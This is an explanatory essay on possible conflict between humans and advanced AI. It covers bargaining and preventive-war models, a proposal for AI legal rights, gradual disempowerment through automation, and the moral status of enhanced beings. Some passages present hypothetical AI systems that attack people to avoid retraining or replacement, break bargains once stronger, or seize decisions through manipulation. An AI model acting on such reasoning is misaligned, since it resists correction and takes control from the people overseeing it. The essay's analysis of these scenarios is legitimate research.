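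Bargaining can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war but expect them to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 100, and whoever wins a war in the first takes both prizes. War costs each side 10. The machine's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 in the second period. If humans fight now, they have a 0.7 chance of getting 200, which is worth 130 after the cost of war. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, the machine could expect 90 from fighting, or 80 after costs, and will accept no less, so humans get at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to humans, less than the 130 they expect from war, so they attack.

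The war wastes 20, and both sides can see a better arrangement. If humans took all of the first prize and 40 of the second, they would have 140 and the machine would have 60, which is more than the 50 it expects from a war. But in the second period, the machine could get at least 80 by threatening to fight, and no promise it makes in the first period can stop it from doing so. The machine's future strength creates this problem even if the machine has no hostile intentions in the first period.

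With these numbers, humans attack only if they expect the machine's chance to rise above 0.8. A smaller rise leaves room for a deal. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rivals may be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually, because they can keep adjusting the terms. Embryo selection takes a generation to have any effect, so enhanced and ordinary people would have decades to make such adjustments. AI ability could rise much faster, and Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, including any caused by AI systems improving themselves.

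States have sometimes attacked a rival before it could become more powerful. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to grow stronger.

Some agreements would themselves shift power. A machine that accepted an off-switch, for example, would be weaker in every later dispute, so it could not treat the switch as a small concession to trade for something else. Even a limited right to self-improvement would also shift power, by making the machine somewhat stronger the next time the two sides bargained. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make binding commitments that people can't. If they could make these commitments only to each other, they might settle their own disputes while people remained unable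 to trust them.

Goldstein also expects a war with machines to be hard to limit. Human enemies have often observed boundaries that both could recognise, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, because each had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may stand in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, to create a border both sides could recognise.

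The model treats "humans" as one player who can see the shift coming and decide to act. In reality, the people who profit from a system may be the least willing to switch it off. For now, an attack by humans would mostly mean shutting systems down or retraining them, which would involve far smaller losses than a war. The calculation may therefore describe governments' relations with each other better than people's relations with machines. Amadori and colleagues report that, according to the dominance doctrine, even a small lead in automated AI research could grow until the leader could disable its rivals' defences with little loss to itself. A government that believed this about a rival would be in the same position as the humans in the example. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence.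 Such a war could start even if the AI system in question was entirely obedient or had not yet been built.

### Rights for AI as a route to peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that machines have something to lose. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to replace or retrain it, and courts and police will support the owner. A capable system with other goals therefore has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

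| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individual self-interest making everyone worse off. Threatening the machine with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst.

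A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably help either. It would work by making people treat machines better than they otherwise would, at a loss to themselves. With the payoffs above, people could make obedience the machine's better option by giving up 1,500 of their 5,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no concession would work, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the machine alone. The machine might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

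Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because no court could punish the winner of a war, but they could make small deals, such as trading a vaccine for computing time. The agents in Anthropic's employee market already haggle competently, though they do it for their users and keep nothing. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack. AI systems would also have money to lose, so courts could fine them for breaking the law.

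That calculation assumes that both sides value a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that impatience would generally just increase the number of deals required. This is too optimistic, because if each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less to the parties than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which never reaches 5,000. A 0.1 per cent chance after each deal that trade will end for good has the same effect. Trading is better than attacking in this model only if the loss per deal is below 0.06 per cent. Parties that made thousands of deals a day might easily meet that condition, so the proposal could still work, but only if trade is fast and both sides are patient.

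Even then, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but think granting AIs rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade promotes peace, but the people studied could all harm one another and lived under governments that could punish violence. Trade also did not prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914.

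The most obvious risk is that machines would use their earnings to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would fine them heavily for building up power. These limits are meant to prevent the kind of power shift that makes bargaining fail. They would work only while people could detect violations and collect the fines.

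Salib and Goldstein concede that none of this would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack while losing almost nothing and would need nothing that people had to sell. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true, partly because it might still gain from buying work from people who were worse at everything. But a less powerful AI could still break a contract if it expected to gain more from taking what people own than from continuing to trade with them, and every increase in its strength makes that more likely. If people foresee this, they have a reason to stop trading, or to attack, while they still can.

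Rights for AI could therefore help most while each side can hurt the other and has something the other wants. Nobody knows how long this would last. Afterwards, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures, and the AI would keep its bargains only if doing so was one of its goals.

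## How people could lose control gradually, without a fight

People could also lose control to machines that never attack anyone and want nothing for themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary competition could be enough to cause this. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with machines that did the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer depended on people would gradually stop serving them.

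### Why institutions serve people

Someone who wants a coffee can usually buy one. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and the customer can pay because they earn a wage too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy gives people much of what they want mainly because people do most of the buying and most of the work, and less because of deliberate pressure such as strikes and boycotts.

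Governments also need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and clerks, and mostly obey the law without constant policing. States had a reason to build schools and extend the vote because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even culture depends on people, because ideas have spread through human minds, and a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

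All of this dependence weakens as machines take over the work. Suppose an insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices. A rival that keeps its staff loses customers, so it does the same. Neither insurer wants to disempower anyone, and the AI only processes claims. Tax law may add to the pressure, since an employer pays payroll tax for a person but not for a program. Expectations may also add to it, because a student who thinks AI will handle claims in five years will train for something else, leaving insurers with fewer people to hire.

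The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, or even get richer, while their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy because businesses run by machines can outbid them for land and energy. Which happens depends a good deal on how much people can still earn from work.

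### The most a worker can earn

If a machine can prepare a company's accounts for $100 as well as a person can, the company has no reason to pay a person more than $100 to do it. So where a machine can fully substitute for a person, the person's wage can't stay above the machine's cost for the same work.

That cost may fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 job would cost $7.69 after one year and 59 cents after two. A person doing one such job an hour and competing at that price would then earn at most $4.72 in an eight-hour day.

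Real jobs will probably get cheaper more slowly than that. Even on benchmarks, the yearly fall in price slows from about 75-fold when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. At 4.7-fold a year, the $100 job would cost $4.53 after two years. The rate also varies between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

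Most jobs also include work whose cost no benchmark measures. Suppose $80 of the $100 pays for computing and $20 pays a person to check the result. If only the computing gets 13 times cheaper each year, the job still costs $20.47 after two years. Checking can be expensive because a machine's mistakes are often hard to spot. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test that used office projects with thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3 per cent of tasks, at more than $31 a task. That comes to over $1,000 for each fully correct result, not including the cost of checking which results are correct.

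*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a worker's pay is protected more by how hard the work is to measure than by how much skill it takes. By this argument, a tax accountant's pay is less protected than that of someone who settles inheritance disputes, because a computer can check a tax return. But the protection for settling disputes could disappear suddenly if somebody found a good way to measure how well it is done.

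### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a standard reason to think people would still have work. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the popular version of this idea, in which a superintelligence might trade even with ants because its time would be worth more elsewhere.

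Suppose a machine can write 60 letters or grow 20 kilos of vegetables in an hour, while a person can write one letter or grow one kilo. In the time each needs to grow a kilo, the machine could write three letters and the person could write one. If the person grows a kilo and trades it to the machine for two letters, both gain. The person gets two letters for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine gets a kilo for the time it takes to write two letters instead of three.

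But the person's hour saves the machine only three minutes. If anyone can rent such a machine for $1 an hour, nobody will pay more than 5 cents for the person's hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from the trade, but not that the person can live on what they earn. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

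Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI could be different, because it might compete with people at nearly all mental work, including whatever they moved into. Newer models work out what would follow. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a worker whose job machines also do earns

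wage = *A* × *c*

where *c* is the computing power needed to do the worker's job and *A* is the value of one unit of it. People whose jobs machines could do but don't earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate them.

Restrepo proves that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they did before AI, a less bleak result for wages than the comparison with horses suggests. This is because some of them could always withdraw and produce things the old way, so an efficient economy must pay them at least what they could earn by doing so. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the people who withdrew also needed land, they would have to outbid data centres for it, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less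 confident that workers would gain. They point out that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, unlike today's, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

In this model, labour's share of income shrinks even if nobody's pay falls. Let *H* be the computing power needed to replace all human work and *Q* the total computing power in the economy. Labour's share can't exceed *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 100 and *Q* grows from 100 to 900, that limit falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

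Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains come to roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. The world's AI computing capacity was about 10²² in 2025, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). It would have to grow 800-fold to 800,000-fold to match all human brains and bring the limit down to half. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports recent growth of 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would take 7 to 14 years. This estimate is very rough. A program that does only one job may need far less computing power than a brain, which would bring the date closer. But AI must also become able to do every essential job, and physical work may hold it back. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if physical tasks take enough computing power to automate, people keep doing them and labour keeps a lasting share of income.

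People might get little warning in the years before full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates economies in which wages can rise with output for a while, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse as machines take over the last of them. Slowing automation could bring workers substantial gains but also mean giving up a growing share of total output.

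### Work that only people can do, and machines that people can own

Some work has value because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see people struggle and succeed. Chess players still compete for prize money even though a phone can beat them all. Restrepo doubts that many jobs are like this. He asks whether parents would refuse a better machine doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less clearly so about weddings, live music or bringing up children. How many people could live on such work depends on how much others can and will spend on it, and very few chess players live on prize money today.

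A more general answer is for people to own the machines, directly or through pension funds, so that they can live well even if machines earn most of the income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Most people buy shares with money saved from wages, so they will have little to buy them with once wages have fallen. A household that owns a few shares of an AI company, perhaps through a pension fund, also gets income from them but has hardly any say in what the company does.

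### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, that governments invest in schools and hospitals partly because they need productive taxpayers. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would have less reason to do so and might neglect its citizens.

One comparison is with rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the view that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the ruler can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, the need for an educated workforce helped bring about democracy within two generations.

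Oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The small Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, so a government that doesn't need people's taxes can still treat them generously. But those citizens have little say in how their country is run, so their situation is closer to relative disempowerment than to neglect.

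Pensioners are another reason to doubt that governments provide for people only when they are useful to the economy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. But these countries still depend on younger people's work, so their treatment of pensioners doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

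In other ways, AI could be worse than oil. An oil-rich ruler still depends on people like the officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991. A government with automated police would not need such people, and it might predict a protest and stop it before it began. AI profits may also be harder to tax, because a company can move its profits and much of its computing abroad, while an oil field cannot be moved.

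### Why one institution might not correct another

Voters could respond by taxing the machines' owners and sharing out the money. This might well solve the economic problem, but *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people who once paid for the state would then live on payments from it. They would rely more on the state's goodwill at a time when it had less need of them.

Institutions also influence one another, so damage to one can spread to others. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. An AI industry that earned most of a country's income could do the same on a larger scale, and each favourable law would help it earn more.

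Voters also have to agree on what to demand, and that depends partly on culture. A harmful idea used to need human followers, so it could not spread far if it destroyed too many of them. Machines can now write, recommend and summarise ideas without that limit, and can test thousands of versions to find the one people find hardest to stop reading. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared its conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can pass from one machine to another through human culture without anyone intending it.

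People may also like what machines offer. A chatbot can be patient at any hour, including when most friends are asleep. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture full of AI companions and AI-made films is not obviously bad. They worry that people would be less able to steer such a culture and would have less time to learn to resist its worst products, the way they have slowly learned to distrust spam.

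Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly react. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback loops that make matters worse, but real societies also push back. Jedlička compares such a reaction to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who fear losing their place to machines could strike, vote for bans or turn to violence long before the machines could replace them.

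The prospect of resistance is a good objection to the idea that losing control would be smooth or inevitable. It offers less reassurance about the outcome, because resistance depends on leverage that automation removes. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. A national ban on automated insurance protects claims staff only until customers buy cheaper policies from abroad. Resistance should therefore work best early on, when the harm is still small and many people see no reason to resist.

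### Handing decisions to better decision-makers

People might also give up control because machines make better decisions. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions, so people hand over most of the decisions where competence matters. The systems may also take over other decisions by manipulating the situation. The conclusion is that people will no longer control the future, and that a future they don't control will be bad by human standards. Manipulation would require a machine that sought power, but willing delegation may be enough for people to lose control.

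The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared people in this position to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from one who interviews well. This comparison fits cases where the AI might have its own aims. If the AI does only what people ask, people are more like Conitzer's ants, who could ask for sugar but not much else.

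The main reply, also from AI Impacts, is that owning far superior software has not generally disempowered people. A driver who lets a satnav choose every turn still decides where to go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

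The reply is convincing as long as people can still take the decision back. Suppose a city council lets an AI system draw up its budget. In the first year, the council can reject the budget and ask its finance staff for another. Twenty years later, the staff have retired and nobody has replaced them. The council can still reject the budget, but it then has to ask the same system, or a similar one, for an alternative. Its legal powers haven't changed, and the system has never disobeyed. Keeping a few people who can still write a budget would preserve the council's choice, but a council short of money would be tempted to cut those jobs. The argument's last step is also open to dispute, since a future that people didn't control could still be good for them. In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand over such power.

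Before machines replace people entirely, people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests. A journalist who publishes whatever an assistant drafts might produce ten times as many articles as a careful colleague. Readers may then see mostly articles that carry a human name but contain judgements no person really made.

### What the data show so far

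The clearest sign of replacement is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. They found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were mostly in jobs where AI does the work itself instead of helping someone do it.

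A revision in August 2026 put the gap at 19 per cent between young people's employment in the occupations more exposed to AI and in the others. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the others. If both groups started at 100, they ended at about 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations, and the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Across all ages there was little or no gap. So far, employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them or cutting their pay.

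The cause is also uncertain. According to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, but it shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales manager lowers employment in exposed jobs without adding to unemployment.

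Some forecasts of faster change have already failed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, from May 2026, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that he had expected more entry-level office jobs to have disappeared by then. Job postings for software engineers had risen 18 per cent in a year while postings overall fell. Uber's chief operating officer found the company's AI costs increasingly hard to justify. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

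Delegation is growing too, though staff at Google DeepMind still hand over only a small share of their code changes entirely to AI. Much of this change would not show up in employment figures, because a manager who approves whatever the AI recommends still counts as employed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also propose tracking the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, among other measures.

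## Whether more capable beings would oppress ordinary people, and whether they could justify it

A ruler who no longer needs people's work may still treat them well, as the Gulf monarchies treat their citizens. How likely machines or posthumans are to do so is a separate question from whether they would be wrong not to. People kill rats that get into the kitchen, and most think they are entitled to. A being as far above people as people are above rats might think, perhaps correctly, that it was entitled to kill people.

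History and psychology are the best guides to what more capable beings would do. How they would be entitled to treat ordinary people depends on moral status, which is how much, and in what way, a being counts morally in its own right. Oppression is unjust by definition, so nobody could justify it as such. A posthuman who wanted to defend harsh treatment of ordinary people would have to argue, as slaveholders did, that it was fair and therefore not oppression.

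### Saddles and spurs

In 2001 George Annas, an American professor of health law, told a panel at the World Conference Against Racism that human genetic engineering could divide humanity into "super-humans" and slaves (Health-e News, *Genetic engineering widens the wealth gap*, 2001). He thought "gene-ism" could become more destructive than racism, because scientists would concentrate on the 0.1 per cent of genes in which people differ rather than the 99.9 per cent they share.

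With Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, Annas later proposed treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. They reasoned, in a passage Bostrom quotes, that posthumans would probably see "normal" humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter, and that the normals might kill the posthumans first to prevent this. The normals' motive would be much like that of a state that attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger, so they could attack even if the posthumans felt no contempt for anyone.

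In a 2004 article for *Foreign Policy*, Francis Fukuyama suggested that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism. Rich democracies slowly accepted that being human entitles someone to equal rights. He thinks this principle rests on a belief in a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. People who had changed that essence in themselves might ask why they should have only the same rights as everyone else.

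Cook's *Our Post-Human Future*, a review of Fukuyama's 2002 book of that name, explains the argument that natural differences between people stay within limits, which enhancement might remove. Its example is the basketball player Michael Jordan, who could jump much further than most people but not the length of the court. Fukuyama asked what would happen to political rights if it became possible to "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". Thomas Jefferson used this image shortly before his death in 1826, when he wrote that nobody is born that way, and Fukuyama fears that biotechnology could change this.

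Bostrom replies that people already differ greatly in strength and intelligence, and that laws protect the weak even though abilities are unequal. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. He also doubts that people would divide neatly into the enhanced and the unenhanced. One person might have a better memory and another a longer life, and many would have only slight improvements, so there would be no sharp line between the two groups.

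In *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes compares people who imagine posthumans to sixteenth-century peasants trying to imagine "post-monarchists". Most people today live without a powerful king but don't think of themselves as a group because of it, just as people with pacemakers or nose jobs don't see themselves as a new species. Hughes expects future conflicts to be about access, between those who want enhancement available to everyone and the companies and governments that would restrict it. A reply to Fukuyama in the magazine *Reason* argues that political equality has never rested on biology, since tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was a "natural".

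These are good reasons to doubt that the enhanced and the unenhanced would form two armies. But the history of slavery also shows that people can enslave others who are just as able as they are, so it offers little reassurance about a world where the masters really are more able. Height is also a poor comparison, because tall and short people belong to the same families and social classes. If rich families bought enhancements for several generations, married each other and sent their children to the same schools, the enhanced would have much more in common than tall people do, and would find it easier to act together.

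For now, enhancement is too weak to let anyone oppress others, since embryo selection might add only a few IQ points. Bostrom's optimism about enhanced people does not extend to AI. He wrote in 2005 that anyone creating a being so capable that a few of its kind could take over the planet would have to make sure it had humane inclinations, and he named superintelligent machines as a case that might arise within a few decades.

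The philosopher Allen Buchanan describes a subtler danger that requires no malice. Every society has what he calls a dominant cooperative scheme, the main set of practices through which people work, trade and take part in public life. The scheme determines which abilities people need. Someone who couldn't read could manage well on a medieval farm but would struggle to hold most jobs today, even though nobody invented office work to exclude them. If most people became enhanced, they would probably reorganise work and government around their new abilities. A town council might publish a 4,000-page budget at nine in the morning and hold a public vote on it at noon. Ordinary residents could still vote, but they wouldn't have time to understand the budget.

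Of these dangers, Buchanan's seems the most likely, because milder versions already happen. Many elderly people find it hard to park a car or book a doctor's appointment now that both often require a smartphone. The people who designed these systems just found the new way more convenient, and had nothing against the elderly.

### Who counts as competent

Exclusion could go further, and ordinary adults could lose the right to run their own lives. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes an argument for this by the philosopher Daniel Wikler. People with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but become incompetent when they move to a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. The city is dangerous for them, so humane governments supervise them and take away some of their rights for their own protection.

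Wikler then imagines a society in which most people have enhanced their intelligence. If they arranged it to suit themselves, a person of ordinary intelligence might be as lost there as the farm worker is in the city. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away ordinary people's rights, with humanitarian intent, and answers "in a word: yes". An adult who could once sign a contract, refuse an operation or live alone might then need a guardian's permission. Hanson thinks this is a good test for anyone who believes that a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives, because they would have to accept the same treatment from people much cleverer than themselves.

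*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a classical liberal reply. Liberals allow competent people to restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but this does not give the enhanced a right to restrict people who are competent by ordinary standards. Similarly, in English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people make their own decisions if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. They do not lose this right merely because they choose unwisely or somebody else would choose better.

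A fixed standard does not fully answer Wikler, because decisions could become harder. Someone who understands today's mortgages might not understand one that enhanced lawyers wrote for enhanced borrowers. The English law also requires an "impairment" of the mind or brain before anyone can step in. This protects people of ordinary intelligence only as long as society does not regard being unenhanced as an impairment.

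Wikler's argument is weakest where it treats the environment as fixed. If the majority made the city dangerous for some people, the majority could also make it safer, for example by requiring banks to offer a mortgage that ordinary people can understand. It could also help people decide for themselves instead of deciding for them, an approach that a 2006 United Nations convention on disability encouraged. Both measures would place some burden on the majority, but it should have to show that such help would not work before it takes away people's liberty.

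AI could create the same problem without anyone becoming enhanced, if machines came to do most of the buying, selling and negotiating. In Anthropic's employee market, people with weaker AI agents got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. This kind of result is a better reason to give everyone a good agent than to take such decisions away from people, as a well-meaning guardian might.

### Two ways of counting

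Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, bases equal rights on the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience rather than on belonging to the human species, and would extend them to any ape, posthuman or machine that qualified as a person. This would protect posthumans from people who wanted to deny them rights. But it makes rights depend on mental abilities, and posthumans would have more of those than anyone else.

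Buchanan avoids that difficulty by treating personhood as a threshold. On his view, people have their moral status because they can reason about what to do and hold each other accountable. Anyone who can do this is a person, and doing it better doesn't raise their status, so a posthuman would have the same moral status as an ordinary person. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, compares personhood to a driving licence, which gives a beginner and a racing driver the same right to use the road.

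The other main model bases moral status on interests. A being counts because things can go well or badly for it, and one with more at stake has a stronger claim. This explains why it is worse to kill a chimpanzee than a shrimp, but it could also, alarmingly, give more capable beings a stronger claim than ordinary people.

Suppose a new kind of being gets 100 units of welfare from a kilo of food that would give a human 1 unit. Each kilo that goes to the human then leaves total welfare 99 units lower than it could be. Utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare, therefore implies that the being should get all the food and the human should starve. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick called such a creature a "utility monster" and used it as an objection to utilitarianism.

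The result depends on how welfare grows as well as on the totals. Extra food is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the amount, and *x* is the being's share of the food, the total to maximise is

100 ln(*x*) + ln(1 − *x*)

which is highest when *x* is 100/101. The human then gets about 1 per cent of the food, which may or may not be enough to live on.

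The split also depends on the aim. Suppose again that each extra kilo benefits its recipient as much as the last, but that the aim is to make the human and the being equally well off. The human now gets about 99 per cent, because the being needs so little to reach the same level. This aim, like that of maximising total welfare, treats a unit of human welfare as exactly as important as a unit of the being's. Someone can therefore accept that only interests matter without accepting that whoever benefits most from each kilo should get everything.

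The philosopher David DeGrazia thinks the threshold model is less stable than Buchanan believes. He imagines people in 2145 who have enhanced themselves until they are reliably impartial, rarely act against their better judgement and can foresee the results of their choices. They would regard ordinary people as haphazard moral agents. If ordinary people rank themselves above dogs because dogs are much less accountable for what they do, the enhanced people would have about as good a reason to rank themselves above ordinary people.

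DeGrazia tentatively prefers to drop levels of moral status and give all sentient beings the same status. People could still treat different beings differently. If four people and a dog are on a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the people may throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying than a person would, without assuming that it has a lower status.

This would give ordinary people the same status as any posthuman, but little practical protection. A posthuman who could expect another thousand years of rich experience would have more to lose than an ordinary person with forty years left, so the ordinary person would have to leave the lifeboat. Buchanan's threshold offers more protection, if there is only one threshold.

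### Could there be a status above persons?

Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that there is probably more than one threshold of moral status. He calls beings above the next threshold above ours *post-persons*. Personhood might work like the intermediate class in a language school. Some students in the class speak better Spanish than others, but they are all intermediate students until they improve enough to move up. All humans would be in the same class, which would explain why they are equal, and there could still be a class above them.

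One might object that persons are already inviolable, so no status could protect a being more. Agar replies, drawing on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, that persons are not absolutely inviolable. Most people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop an accident that would destroy a town. Even if it would be right to kill one innocent person to save some very large number of people, it might be wrong to kill a post-person to save the same number.

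Buchanan also points out that nobody can describe what this higher status would be based on. Someone who could read a dictionary in minutes, for example, would just seem very clever. Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty. If the higher status depended on a kind of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do at least a little of it and would already be a post-person. He suggests deferring to cleverer beings on the matter, much as he accepts on mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

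Agar then predicts what those beings would conclude. People already recognise three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning can also improve without limit. Since three levels have appeared within the small range of minds that people know, Agar thinks the vast range above them probably contains others. He compares this to arguing from life on Earth to life on other planets, and considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

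Three cases are still very few, and a rock is a strange example of a level of moral status. Without it, two thresholds remain, and a new kind of ability appears at each. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can give reasons for what they do, unlike sheep. This suggests that a new kind of ability might bring a higher status, but gives little reason to think that being much better at reasoning would.

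Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics. Anyone with enough patience can follow a proof that 0.999… equals 1, and mathematicians gain nothing if people believe it. A post-person would gain a great deal if people believed its claim to a higher status, and on Agar's account ordinary people could never check that claim. Colonial rulers also told their subjects that they were too backward to understand why others should rule them. Agar asks for deference only to sincere beings, but colonial rulers often sincerely believed this.

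### Whether creating post-persons would be wrong

Agar thinks post-persons are possible but argues that nobody should create them. He supposes that they would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, and thinks the results could still be bad enough to count against creating them.

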